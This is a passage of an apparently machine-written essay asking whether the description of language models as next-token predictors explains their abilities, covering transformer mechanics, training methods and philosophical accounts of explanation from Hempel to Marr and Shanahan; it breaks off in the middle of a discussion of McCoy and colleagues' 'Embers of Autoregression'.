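# Whether mechanistic descriptions of language models explain their capabilities

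## How a language model ranks the next token, and what that leaves open

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It scores every word or piece of a word that could come next, adds one of them to the text and repeats. ChatGPT, other chatbots and AI coding assistants work this way. Engineers wrote the code for this loop and can inspect every number it uses, but they did not write instructions for rhyming a couplet or finding a bug in a program. Those abilities arose when developers trained the model on very large amounts of text. Computer scientists, cognitive scientists and philosophers disagree about whether describing the loop explains what the model can do.

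The shortest mechanistic account of a language model, the ranking description, is only that the model scores all candidate next tokens given the text so far and outputs one of them. How much this explains depends partly on what happens inside the model as it produces each token.

### From text to scores

A token is a word or a piece of a word. A program called a tokenizer might cut "running" into "run" and "ning", as 0xkato explains in *How LLMs Actually Work* (2026). A modern model has a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens. Each token has its own row in a large table. The row is a vector, or list of numbers, with 4,096 entries in many models that have about seven billion adjustable numbers. The row for "dog" is the same wherever "dog" appears in a sentence, so the model also has to encode position. Most current models do this by rotating vectors by an angle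 that depends on the token's position.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

Attention moves information between positions. In the sentence "The dog chased the balloon until it burst", the vector at "it" starts out with nothing about balloons in it, and attention can bring that information over from the earlier word. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For one head, the output at position i is

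W_O · Σ_j A_ij · (W_V x_j)

where x_j is the vector at position j, W_V and W_O are matrices of learned numbers, and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. The model works out these weights afresh for every text by comparing vectors, and a position can draw only on itself and what came before it. The feed-forward part then treats each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of values (typically four times as long), applies a simple non-linear function to each value, and shrinks the result back to the original length.

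Each part adds its output to the vector it reads instead of replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. Information that an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total at the final position by one more matrix to produce a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

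Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which turns the current token into a vector and the vector straight into logits. Because it cannot use any earlier token, it can at best approximate how often each token follows each other token, so it gives "Obama" a high score after "Barack". Like GPT-3, it scores every candidate and emits one. Whatever GPT-3 can do beyond approximating these frequencies comes from its layers.

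### From scores to text

A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that for a token with logit z_i

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose that the text so far is "The kettle began to" and, for simplicity, that the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Candidate | Logit | e^logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 2 |
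|---|---|---|---|---|
| boil | 4 | 54.6 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| whistle | 2 | 7.4 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| sing | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

A program can then choose the next token in different ways. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, so only the order of the scores matters. If the logit of "whistle" rose from 2 to 3.9, greedy decoding would still emit "boil" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same change would raise "whistle" from 11% of draws to 46%. The name "ranking description" is therefore slightly imprecise, since under sampling the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order.

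Developers usually sample the next token, because always taking the top one tends to give formulaic or repetitive text, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its introduction to these models. They adjust the sampling with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit before softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, as in the last column, and one below 1 concentrates them on the most likely tokens. None of this changes the model's weights. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples a user sees.

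After choosing a token, the program appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. An unlikely early draw therefore changes the probabilities of all later tokens. If the program draws "whistle", for example, the model next scores continuations of "The kettle began to whistle".

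### Where the numbers come from

The weights, the learned numbers in the matrices, start out random. In pretraining, developers run the model on existing text, and at each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. They then adjust the weights to make the token that actually comes next a little more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. For the text about the kettle, the error would be 0.17 if the next token were "boil" and 3.17 if it were "sing". An algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether to raise or lower each weight. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the main pretraining run for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family of models used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

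This stage produces a base model, which continues documents. In CSET's example, the prompt "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit" leads an OpenAI model to produce working code, because code would come next in such a document. A base model would likely give no useful answer if the same task were phrased as a request beginning "Please write". Developers therefore continue with post-training, which changes the same weights. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and good responses, and this still uses the next-token error, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains.

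After that the objective changes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization drops the scoring model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A newer method uses rewards that a program can check, for instance by running code against tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Each token counts as an action, a finished answer y to a prompt x earns a reward r of 0 or 1, and training maximises the average of

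r(x, y) − β · D_KL

where D_KL measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model and β sets the penalty for drifting. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, describes this as the major new training stage of 2025 and writes that models trained this way learn by themselves to break problems into intermediate steps.

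"Prediction" describes training on checkable rewards less well than it describes pretraining. When a base model gives "boil" a probability of 0.84, that number estimates how often text like this continues with "boil". Reward training has no existing text to match, so a token becomes more probable because answers containing it passed the check, whether or not anyone would have written them.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared RLHF-trained versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine collections of text. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at next-token prediction, even on the kind of chat data they had been tuned for, and further training on the test collections did not close the gap. When continuing their own text, the RLHF versions also gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, against well below 0.7 for base models.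 Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested newer models on transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Here too, post-trained models predicted people's responses worse than base models did. The average effect was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of post-training, but for instruction-tuned Qwen models it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

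After post-training, a model's probabilities also become less reliable as measures of confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that training on next-token error should make a model's confidence match its accuracy, but that the theory doesn't guarantee this after preference training or training with checkable rewards. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested models on 22,267 factual queries and found that the gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in one model after post-training. A post-trained model still scores every token and emits one, so the ranking description remains true, but there is less reason to read the scores as forecasts of text.

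### Four questions in one

Suppose a model fixes a faulty loop in a program by changing "<" to "<=". Someone who asks "how does it do that?" may be asking any of four different questions: why the model produced "<=" at this point, how it finds errors of this kind in general, why training on text enabled it to find errors at all, or why the same network can also rhyme, translate and add.

The short explanation for any single token, such as "<=", is that it had the highest logit or that random sampling selected it. Researchers can explain more because the residual stream is a sum. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, describes prediction as a sum of component outputs, so researchers can calculate how much each attention head or feed-forward layer added to the logit of "<=". This breakdown applies to one token in one context and may not carry over to the next bug.

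It is harder to explain how the model performs a particular kind of task. The cognitive scientist Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that researchers know every multiplication an attention head performs, but not which behaviours it contributes to. They have to run experiments after training to find out.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, separate the question of how training produced an ability from the question of what the finished network encodes. They argue that training depends sensitively on the random starting weights and on the data, and that each update changes the conditions for the next, so some of the obscurity may be impossible to remove. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that the next-token error nevertheless falls in an almost law-like way as developers add weights, data and computation.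 But according to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), there is still no systematic theory of which forms of reasoning will appear at a given scale. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) studies internal features that models learn even though they don't help predict the very next token. One reason such features can form is that attention lets later positions read earlier ones, so training to reduce the error on a later token also changes what the model computes at earlier positions.

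CSET offers an intuition for why learning to predict text produces a broad range of abilities. Anyone who had to predict the next line of a mathematics textbook would do better by knowing some mathematics, and the internet contains text about nearly everything. In an early example from 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a network only to predict product reviews one character at a time, and found that part of it had become very good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The intuition makes it less surprising that one objective yields many abilities, but it doesn't explain which abilities emerge or whether they rely on the same mechanisms.

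### Everything available, and still a dispute

Ettinger and colleagues released the training code, data, intermediate checkpoints and final weights of Olmo 3, so anyone with enough hardware can trace every multiplication behind every token. People with access to all of this still disagree over whether they have an explanation of the model's capabilities, so the disagreement isn't due to secrecy.

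In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that people understand these networks because they designed and built them, know what they are for, and know the mathematical function that training asks them to approximate. They think our inability to predict everything a network will do shows little, because the same is true of pendulums and databases. The blogger kripken (2026) replies, using a division that goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, that we know the network's goal and its arithmetic but not the algorithms in between. Someone can know that a program plays chess, and have the computer that runs it, without knowing that it looks only three moves ahead, a fact that would help an opponent. kripken accepts that the two sides use the word "understanding" differently and that both uses are legitimate. Part of the disagreement is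 therefore about words, but whether a network has an undiscovered search depth, or anything like it, is a factual question.

Two recent experiments examined how much an AI can learn about a neural network from its weights alone. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received the roughly 17,000 weights of small game-playing networks but could not run them. It reliably reconstructed the layout of the games but missed much of the play, such as which action whacks a mole. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. The model recovered some real structure, apparently by recognising familiar patterns, but the study found no evidence that it could trace an arbitrary network. A better reader may be able to, since the weights contain all the necessary information. Understanding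 a network from a complete list of its weights still takes substantial work, even when the network is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than a large language model.

People who find the ranking description inadequate disagree about what is missing. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) objects that it understates what models do when they tell jokes and give advice. Interpretability researchers look for the missing part in the network's internal machinery, and others think that only a general theory of learning or intelligence would supply it. Verse, code and reasoning are good test cases for all of these views. A rhyme constrains the words before it, so a poet who waits until the end of the line to think of one will often get stuck. Code either runs or fails, and models now rewrite very large programs. Each step of reasoning can be right or wrong, and in 2026 models' reasoning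 has extended to proofs of theorems that had been open for decades.

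## What counts as explaining an ability

An accurate description of something can still fail to explain it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes a description explanatory, mostly with examples from physics, biology and neuroscience. People who argue about language models often assume rival answers without stating them. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) find that some linguists say the models predict language without explaining it, while others treat a good enough prediction as an explanation, and that their dispute is therefore partly verbal.

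### Derivation from laws

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and facts about the situation. For example, a copper rod grew longer because someone heated it and copper expands when heated. Anyone who knew the law and the fact beforehand could have predicted the growth, so on this account explanation and prediction have the same structure.

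However, many sound derivations explain nothing. Suppose that a flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow while the sun stands at 45 degrees. Optics and a little trigonometry imply that the pole is ten metres tall, but the shadow is not the reason for its height. A falling barometer likewise lets people predict a storm without explaining it. The philosopher of neuroscience Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, adds an example from physics. Balmer's formula,

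λ = 3645.6 · n² / (n² − 4)

gives the wavelengths of some of the light that hydrogen emits, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). With n = 3 it yields about 6,562, which is the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. It gives no reason why hydrogen should have a line there.

A flagpole's shadow does not cause the pole's height, and Balmer's formula does not describe causes at all. But a language model's weights do cause its output. Under greedy decoding, the weights, the text so far and the rules of arithmetic together imply which token comes next. If this derivation is still a poor explanation of how a model rhymes, the reason must be different from the one that rules out the shadow as an explanation of the pole's height.

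### Parts and what they do

Many philosophers concluded that to explain a phenomenon is to describe the mechanism behind it. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to an end condition. For example, when DNA replicates, the double helix unwinds and exposes slightly charged bases. Complementary bases bond to them, and after several more stages there are two helices. If the stages are written as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever that activity is unknown. The description has to stop at some level of detail, and molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions and rarely go down to quantum physics.

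Craver shows what this standard demands with a case from the study of nerve impulses. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the electric current across the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre:

I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

The four terms cover the charging of the membrane and the flow of potassium, sodium and other ions. Hodgkin and Huxley used this equation to derive the shape, size, threshold and speed of the impulse. Yet they wrote that quite different equations would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well. They had chosen n, m and h to fit their measurements, and used two variables for sodium because two made the fitting easier. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk has pointed out that lookup tables would have served the same purpose. The equation gave a partial explanation when combined with what physiologists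 already knew about ions and membranes, but it did not show why the membrane's permeability changes. That became clear only when later researchers found proteins in the membrane that open and close as channels.

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) generalised this lesson by requiring that an explanatory model's variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and that the mathematical dependencies among them correspond to causal relations. Craver notes that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply any two numbers, though most people don't multiply that way.

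Ross objects to the requirement in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, arguing that some mathematical models in neuroscience explain without mapping onto a mechanism. Weiskopf (2011) makes a similar case in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* for psychological models of how people recognise and categorise objects.

An older approach, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, requires less of the parts. It explains a capacity by analysing it into simpler capacities that, when exercised in an organised way, amount to the original one. A child's ability to add long numbers, for example, breaks down into adding single digits, writing digits in columns and carrying. Cummins thought such an analysis more valuable when the smaller capacities are much less sophisticated than the whole and different in kind from it, so that much of the explanation lies in how they are organised. By this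 measure, analysing "writes a sonnet" into "writes the next word of a sonnet" repeated a hundred times explains little, because choosing each word well is nearly as hard as writing the poem. Craver objects that Cummins sometimes seems satisfied with any sequence of steps that would produce the right output, whether or not the system follows it.

### Redescriptions, sketches and mechanisms

Explanations can therefore fall short in two independent ways: they can leave things out, and they can be wrong about what happens inside.

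Suppose a language model reliably closes brackets in the right order when it writes code. Saying that it "has learned to balance brackets" only redescribes the ability. Saying that early layers track the open brackets and later layers use this information gives a mechanism sketch, which identifies some parts and leaves gaps. A full description of the mechanism would specify which components respond to an opening bracket, what they add to the residual stream, how later components turn that into a higher logit for the right closing bracket, and why the model starts to fail when the nesting gets very deep.

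The phrase "keep track of" in the sketch is what Craver calls a filler term, as are "encode", "process" and "represent". These terms are harmless as placeholders, but people who forget that they are placeholders have only an illusion of understanding. An ideally complete description of a mechanism, though, would contain too much detail for a human to learn anything from it. How much detail is enough depends on the question.

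On the scale of accuracy, a how-possibly explanation describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, and a how-actually explanation describes the one that does. The history of research on protein synthesis, which Machamer and colleagues recount, shows that an explanation can be accurate but incomplete, or can supply a missing step and get it wrong. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that correctly showed where cells assemble proteins and where the energy comes from, but it had no step that put the amino acids in order. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA ordered them because it had holes of different shapes, and each amino acid fell into the hole that fitted it. This was plausible but wrong. Most known RNA turned out to be very similar in species whose DNA differed greatly, so it was unlikely to have the right holes for all their different proteins.

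### Interventions, contrasts and unification

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) distinguishes causes from correlates. One thing directly causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring a storm, so its position is only a correlate of storms. Woodward adds that an explanation should answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and that deeper explanations answer more of them. Someone who understands nerve impulses should be able to say why a fibre stops producing them when tetrodotoxin, a poison, blocks its sodium channels.

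Craver illustrates the value of such knowledge with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees. The animals had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube without dropping it into a trap in the floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. Povinelli then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, but they kept inserting the stick at the far end. Their rule had worked in the original set-up, but they apparently did not know why.

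Some explanations fail because they answer a slightly different question from the one asked. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel recalls how a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than shops. A good explanation makes clear which alternative it addresses.

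For a language model, this point has an exact form. Under softmax, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens a and b depends only on the difference between their logits:

p_a / p_b = e^(z_a − z_b)

In the earlier kettle example, "boil" had a logit of 4, "whistle" 2 and "sing" 1, so "boil" was e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "whistle". A component that adds 1 to the logits of both "boil" and "whistle" leaves this ratio unchanged. It therefore does not help explain why "boil" was more likely than "whistle", although it may help explain why "boil" was more likely than "sing".

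Michael Friedman (1974) and Philip Kitcher (1981) developed another view, that science explains by unifying. Newton's laws explain the tides, the orbits of planets and the fall of an apple partly because they cover all three with the same few patterns of argument. This standard favours accounts that trace many abilities to a single source. Kitcher also required the patterns to be stringent, meaning that they must restrict what anyone can derive from them. This excludes "It happened because God willed it", which covers every event but unifies nothing, because it would fit any other course of events just as well. "The model emitted this token because it had the highest score" is not stringent either, since the same sentence would fit any other token.

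### Marr's cash register

Marr's division, which kripken borrows, is based on the idea that an information-processing system needs several kinds of explanation at once. Marr (1982) introduces these kinds in *Vision* with the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level, which Marr calls computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, and it adds rather than multiplies because people think shopping should follow four rules: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These rules also allow operations other than addition, although Marr says they define it. For example, combining prices x and y into the cube root of x³ + y³ satisfies all four, but would charge about 4.50 for items priced at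 3 and 4. A fifth rule, that an extra one-cent item always adds one cent to the bill, leaves only addition for prices in whole cents. With that rule included, the argument still has the form Marr wanted, because it starts from the demands of the task and shows that only one operation meets them.

The middle level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it follows. A cash register might use decimal digits, start with the rightmost column and carry when a sum exceeds 9. It could also use binary digits, but Roman numerals would be a poor choice, especially for multiplication. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil and a machine with transistors can follow the same steps. A computer that could not lose at tic-tac-toe was once built from wooden Tinkertoys.

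Marr held that complete understanding requires all three levels, but considered the top one especially important. Trying to understand vision by studying only neurons, Marr wrote, is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. The shapes of feathers and wings make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. The levels are only loosely connected, so an explanation at the wrong level can fail to explain the phenomenon. The afterimage seen after staring at a lamp is mainly due to physical machinery. Neurons are also involved when a drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention that the drawing fits two different solid shapes.

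In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, Egan describes a common kind of explanation close to Marr's top level. A theorist proposes that a system computes a certain mathematical function, and shows how computing it in the system's normal environment amounts to exercising the ability. If mechanists are right, such a model explains the ability only to the extent that it also reveals the mechanism.

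*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models by asking what function shaped them, what solutions they seem to have found, and how their weights and units implement those solutions. The top level is the hardest to apply. Developers know the training objective exactly, but nobody has written down rules for rhyming or debugging that serve the same purpose as the shopper's rules about prices. There has been some progress at the lower levels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) sorts interpretability research roughly by Marr's levels and concludes that existing methods give partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the models' high-level capabilities.

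### The square peg

An argument by Hilary Putnam applies to derivations from weights. Lugg (1974) sets it out in *Putnam on reductionism* in order to dispute it. A square peg slightly less than an inch across passes through a square hole one inch wide, but not through a round hole one inch wide. In principle, a physicist could list every particle in the peg and the board and deduce from the laws of physics that the peg will pass through only the square hole. Putnam argued that being able to deduce the result from this list does not guarantee that the list explains it.

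A much shorter explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid, and the peg is about 1.41 inches from corner to corner, which is more than the width of the round hole. This explanation applies equally to oak and steel pegs. It also shows that a square peg would fit through the hole if its sides were shorter than about 0.71 inches. The list of particles implies all this too, but nobody could work it out by reading the list. Similarly, a list of a language model's weights implies every token the model emits. The facts that matter for rhyming, if there are any as simple as the peg's diagonal, are somewhere in that list, but they would also be hard to find by reading it.

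Mechanists can accept nearly all of this. Rigid objects with corners are parts with an organisation, so the short explanation is mechanistic, and a mechanism doesn't have to be described at the level of particles. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, stress that mechanisms contain other mechanisms and that no single level is the mechanistic one. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, goes further and defends the detailed account, arguing that a physical explanation is still an explanation even though it may contain more than most people want, and that whether to prefer the more general one depends on what people want to know.

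If a mechanism can be at any level, as the mechanist replies, something has to determine which parts and which level make a good explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have not provided an adequate rule. Woodward's test helps in the case of the peg. Replacing oak with steel doesn't change the result and shaving the corners might, so the explanation should mention the corners and leave out the material. In a neural network with billions of weights, researchers have to discover what corresponds to the corners before they can apply the test.

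### One system or every system

Aerodynamics explains how sparrows, bats and aircraft can fly, but not which muscles a sparrow uses to turn. Someone who has traced those muscles knows how sparrows turn, but may still not know what a flying machine without muscles would need.

The same distinction applies to abilities such as reasoning and writing code. An account of how one model finds faulty loops describes a mechanism in that model. A theory of intelligence would explain what intelligence is and why some systems have it, whatever they are made of. Such a theory might imply that any good debugger must keep some record of how variables change, without showing how a particular model does so. Knowing the parts of one system doesn't automatically yield a theory, either. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised this concern by applying neuroscientists' methods to a microprocessor.

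An account can have little detail without being general. Machamer and colleagues separate how abstract a description is from how many cases it covers. The scheme "DNA → RNA → protein" holds for almost all life on Earth, while "RNA → protein" is just as abstract but holds only for certain viruses. A simple diagram of one model's rhyming circuit might therefore apply only to that model.

A working system isn't a theory of its own ability. Marr complained that AI researchers had for too long treated a program that carried out a task as a theory of that task, even though they often had to run the program to learn whether it could handle a particular case. Suzuki and Sugawara make a similar distinction for human language. A language model that learns grammar without built-in grammatical rules is evidence against the claim that nobody could learn grammar without them, so it can offer a how-possibly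 explanation. To explain how people actually learn grammar, the model would have to take in the same kind of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour and resemble the brain's workings at some suitable level of abstraction. They conclude that current models do not meet these conditions.

### Applying the standards to neural networks

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) apply the mechanists' standard directly. Their term "Re-description Fallacy" refers to trying to settle what a model can do by pointing out that it predicts tokens or multiplies matrices. They argue that even a complete mathematical description of the network as one enormous function would be useless on its own for explaining the network's behaviour in a specific context. This is close to Putnam's argument about descriptions of particles.

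Millière and Buckner are equally strict about evidence from inside the model. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property of the text from the model's activations, such as a word's part of speech. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond makes no use of the word. Likewise, a successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. The interpretability researchers Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi also make causal explanation part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability.

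Researchers also need to know what ability they are explaining. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study in which GPT-3 performed about as well as nine-year-olds on standard tests of whether someone understands that other people can hold false beliefs. Its performance dropped sharply when another researcher made small changes to the tests. An account of how GPT-3 understood other minds would therefore have explained an ability the model may not have had.

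Williams and colleagues agree that interpretability should look for mechanisms, but they reject the field's assumption that studying behaviour is a separate and lesser activity. Patterns of error help to identify the steps a system follows, as Marr had argued, because different algorithms fail differently when they lack critical information. Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that every network has one true division into parts. Some methods for finding features produce more, finer features or fewer, coarser ones, depending on settings the researcher chooses. They think this may not be a defect, because one division may be better for controlling outputs and another for understanding how a model handles new cases. They want researchers to judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

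*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tries to map the whole range of explanations in the field by classifying them along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies the scheme to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts to get new ones right. The axes help to show when two explanations compete. An account of which attention heads raised the logit of "<=" in one prompt and an account of how the ability to repair loops grew during training differ in level and temporal scope, so both can be true, whereas two accounts of what the same heads do in the same prompt may well conflict.

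### Tests for a proposed explanation

The tests below combine these standards. Most explanations in any science pass some of the tests only in part. Tests 3 and 4 apply to claims about how a particular model works, so a general theory of an ability can be good without passing them.

1. The explanation specifies the ability, the conditions under which it fails, and the alternative outcome it has in view.
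2. It accounts for the ability through simpler capacities or stringent general principles, instead of restating that the system has it.
3. The parts it describes correspond to parts of the model, and the dependencies among them to causal relations.
4. Interventions on those parts change the model's behaviour as the explanation predicts.
5. It marks its gaps openly, without using words such as "represents" to cover unknown steps.
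6. It correctly predicts cases other than the ones that suggested it, including some failures.
7. It includes the details that make a difference to the ability and leaves out those that don't.
8. It makes its scope clear, whether that is one model, a family of models or every system with the ability.

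## The case that next-token prediction explains enough

People who think next-token prediction explains enough seldom rely only on the description of a model as ranking possible next tokens. They add that training turned the model's scores into estimates of how human text continues. On this view, a model fixes a faulty loop because a corrected line would probably come next in text of that kind. This addition matters because it ties the model's abilities to what people have written, which means the claim could turn out to be wrong.

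### Prediction as an engineering fact

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that someone who prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of the vast public body of human text, rather than asking about history. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, as are "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle" and "the Shire" after a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned to. The first answer is a fact about the world, the second is part of a nursery rhyme and the third is a fact about a novel, but the model predicts likely next words in all three cases.

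Shanahan concludes that words like "knows" and "believes" can mislead when applied to language models. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. An encyclopedia contains the fact without believing it, whereas a person who believes it can look at a map and change their mind. The argument is strongest for the bare model, the function that turns text into probabilities. A chatbot is a larger system built around that function, and Shanahan thinks these words become less misleading as such systems gain ways to look things up, see and act.

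Shanahan calls prediction an "engineering fact" and finds it remarkable that prediction is enough for models to sometimes solve reasoning problems that are not in their training data. He is answering the objection that models that solve such problems must do more than "just" predict tokens. (*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* replies that the same attitude would reduce them to mere number crunchers.) Prediction is enough because a model represents an immensely complex distribution over possible texts, rather than only cutting and pasting fragments of its training text. In that distribution, the likeliest continuation of a well-phrased problem is an attempt to solve it. People have published many problems along with correct answers, so the likeliest attempt is sometimes correct. The same applies to made-up patterns. After "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", the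 best continuation of "crick, crack ->" is "cruck".

This is a reason to expect that a good enough predictor would solve problems, but it does not explain how a network predicts so well. Shanahan finds it plausible that a large model has acquired some fairly general mechanism for completing patterns, and holds that we could fully trust its unaided reasoning only by reverse-engineering it and finding a mechanism that follows logic. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) rejects some readers' interpretation of the original paper as saying that models are nothing but predictors. The original said that many tasks demanding intelligence in people "can be reduced to" next-token prediction, and Shanahan now prefers "cast as". Casting debugging as prediction, for example, still leaves open how the model does it. Shanahan's position is therefore deflationary about vocabulary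 but compatible with a search for mechanisms.

### Stochastic parrots

The best-known deflationary phrase comes from a different argument, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by how likely the forms are to combine but "without any reference to meaning". Bender and colleagues reason that a language pairs forms with meanings, and training text supplies only the forms. They also argue that a model, unlike people in conversation, has no intentions and doesn't keep track of what the other person knows, so readers supply the coherence they find in its text. Most of the paper concerns the harms that follow, such as biased training data and fluent text for which nobody is accountable. Lin points out that the remark about stitching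 was one part of this broad critique, and that it became a general theory of language models only after other people took it out of that context.

Shanahan takes no stand on whether a model's words have meaning, but denies that models assemble fragments. One can accept either claim without the other. The claim that a model's words lack meaning also does little to explain particular abilities. A pocket calculator has no communicative intent, but an engineer can explain completely how it adds. Similarly, if a language model has no access to meaning, that rules out one explanation of how it debugs code, but doesn't explain how it finds the bug.

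Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, still holds that training on strings can teach only patterns of form. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender went further in a lecture, comparing chatbots to a Magic 8 ball, a fortune-telling toy, and saying that correct output is "just by chance". This follows from the argument about form if it means that nothing in the system aims at truth, but it is false if it means that correct answers are flukes. Language models can rewrite very large programs so that they still run, which would not happen by chance. For the same reason, the word "haphazardly" no longer fits, whatever one thinks about meaning.

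### Deriving failures from the training task

Neither argument lets us predict which problems a model will get wrong. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) try to do this in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression is another name for predicting each token from those before it, and the embers are the traces it leaves in a model's behaviour on other tasks. Their method, which comes from biology and from Marr's top level, is to understand a system by finding out what problem shaped it. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds a year and retrieve them months later. They do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds.

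The problem that shaped language models is predicting the next word of internet text with a neural network. McCoy and colleagues infer that a model will do better on tasks that are common in such text, better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, and somewhat better when the input is likely. They expect this even for tasks such as decoding a cipher, where probability has no bearing on which answer is right. Their reason for the effect of the answer's probability starts from Bayes' rule:

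P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

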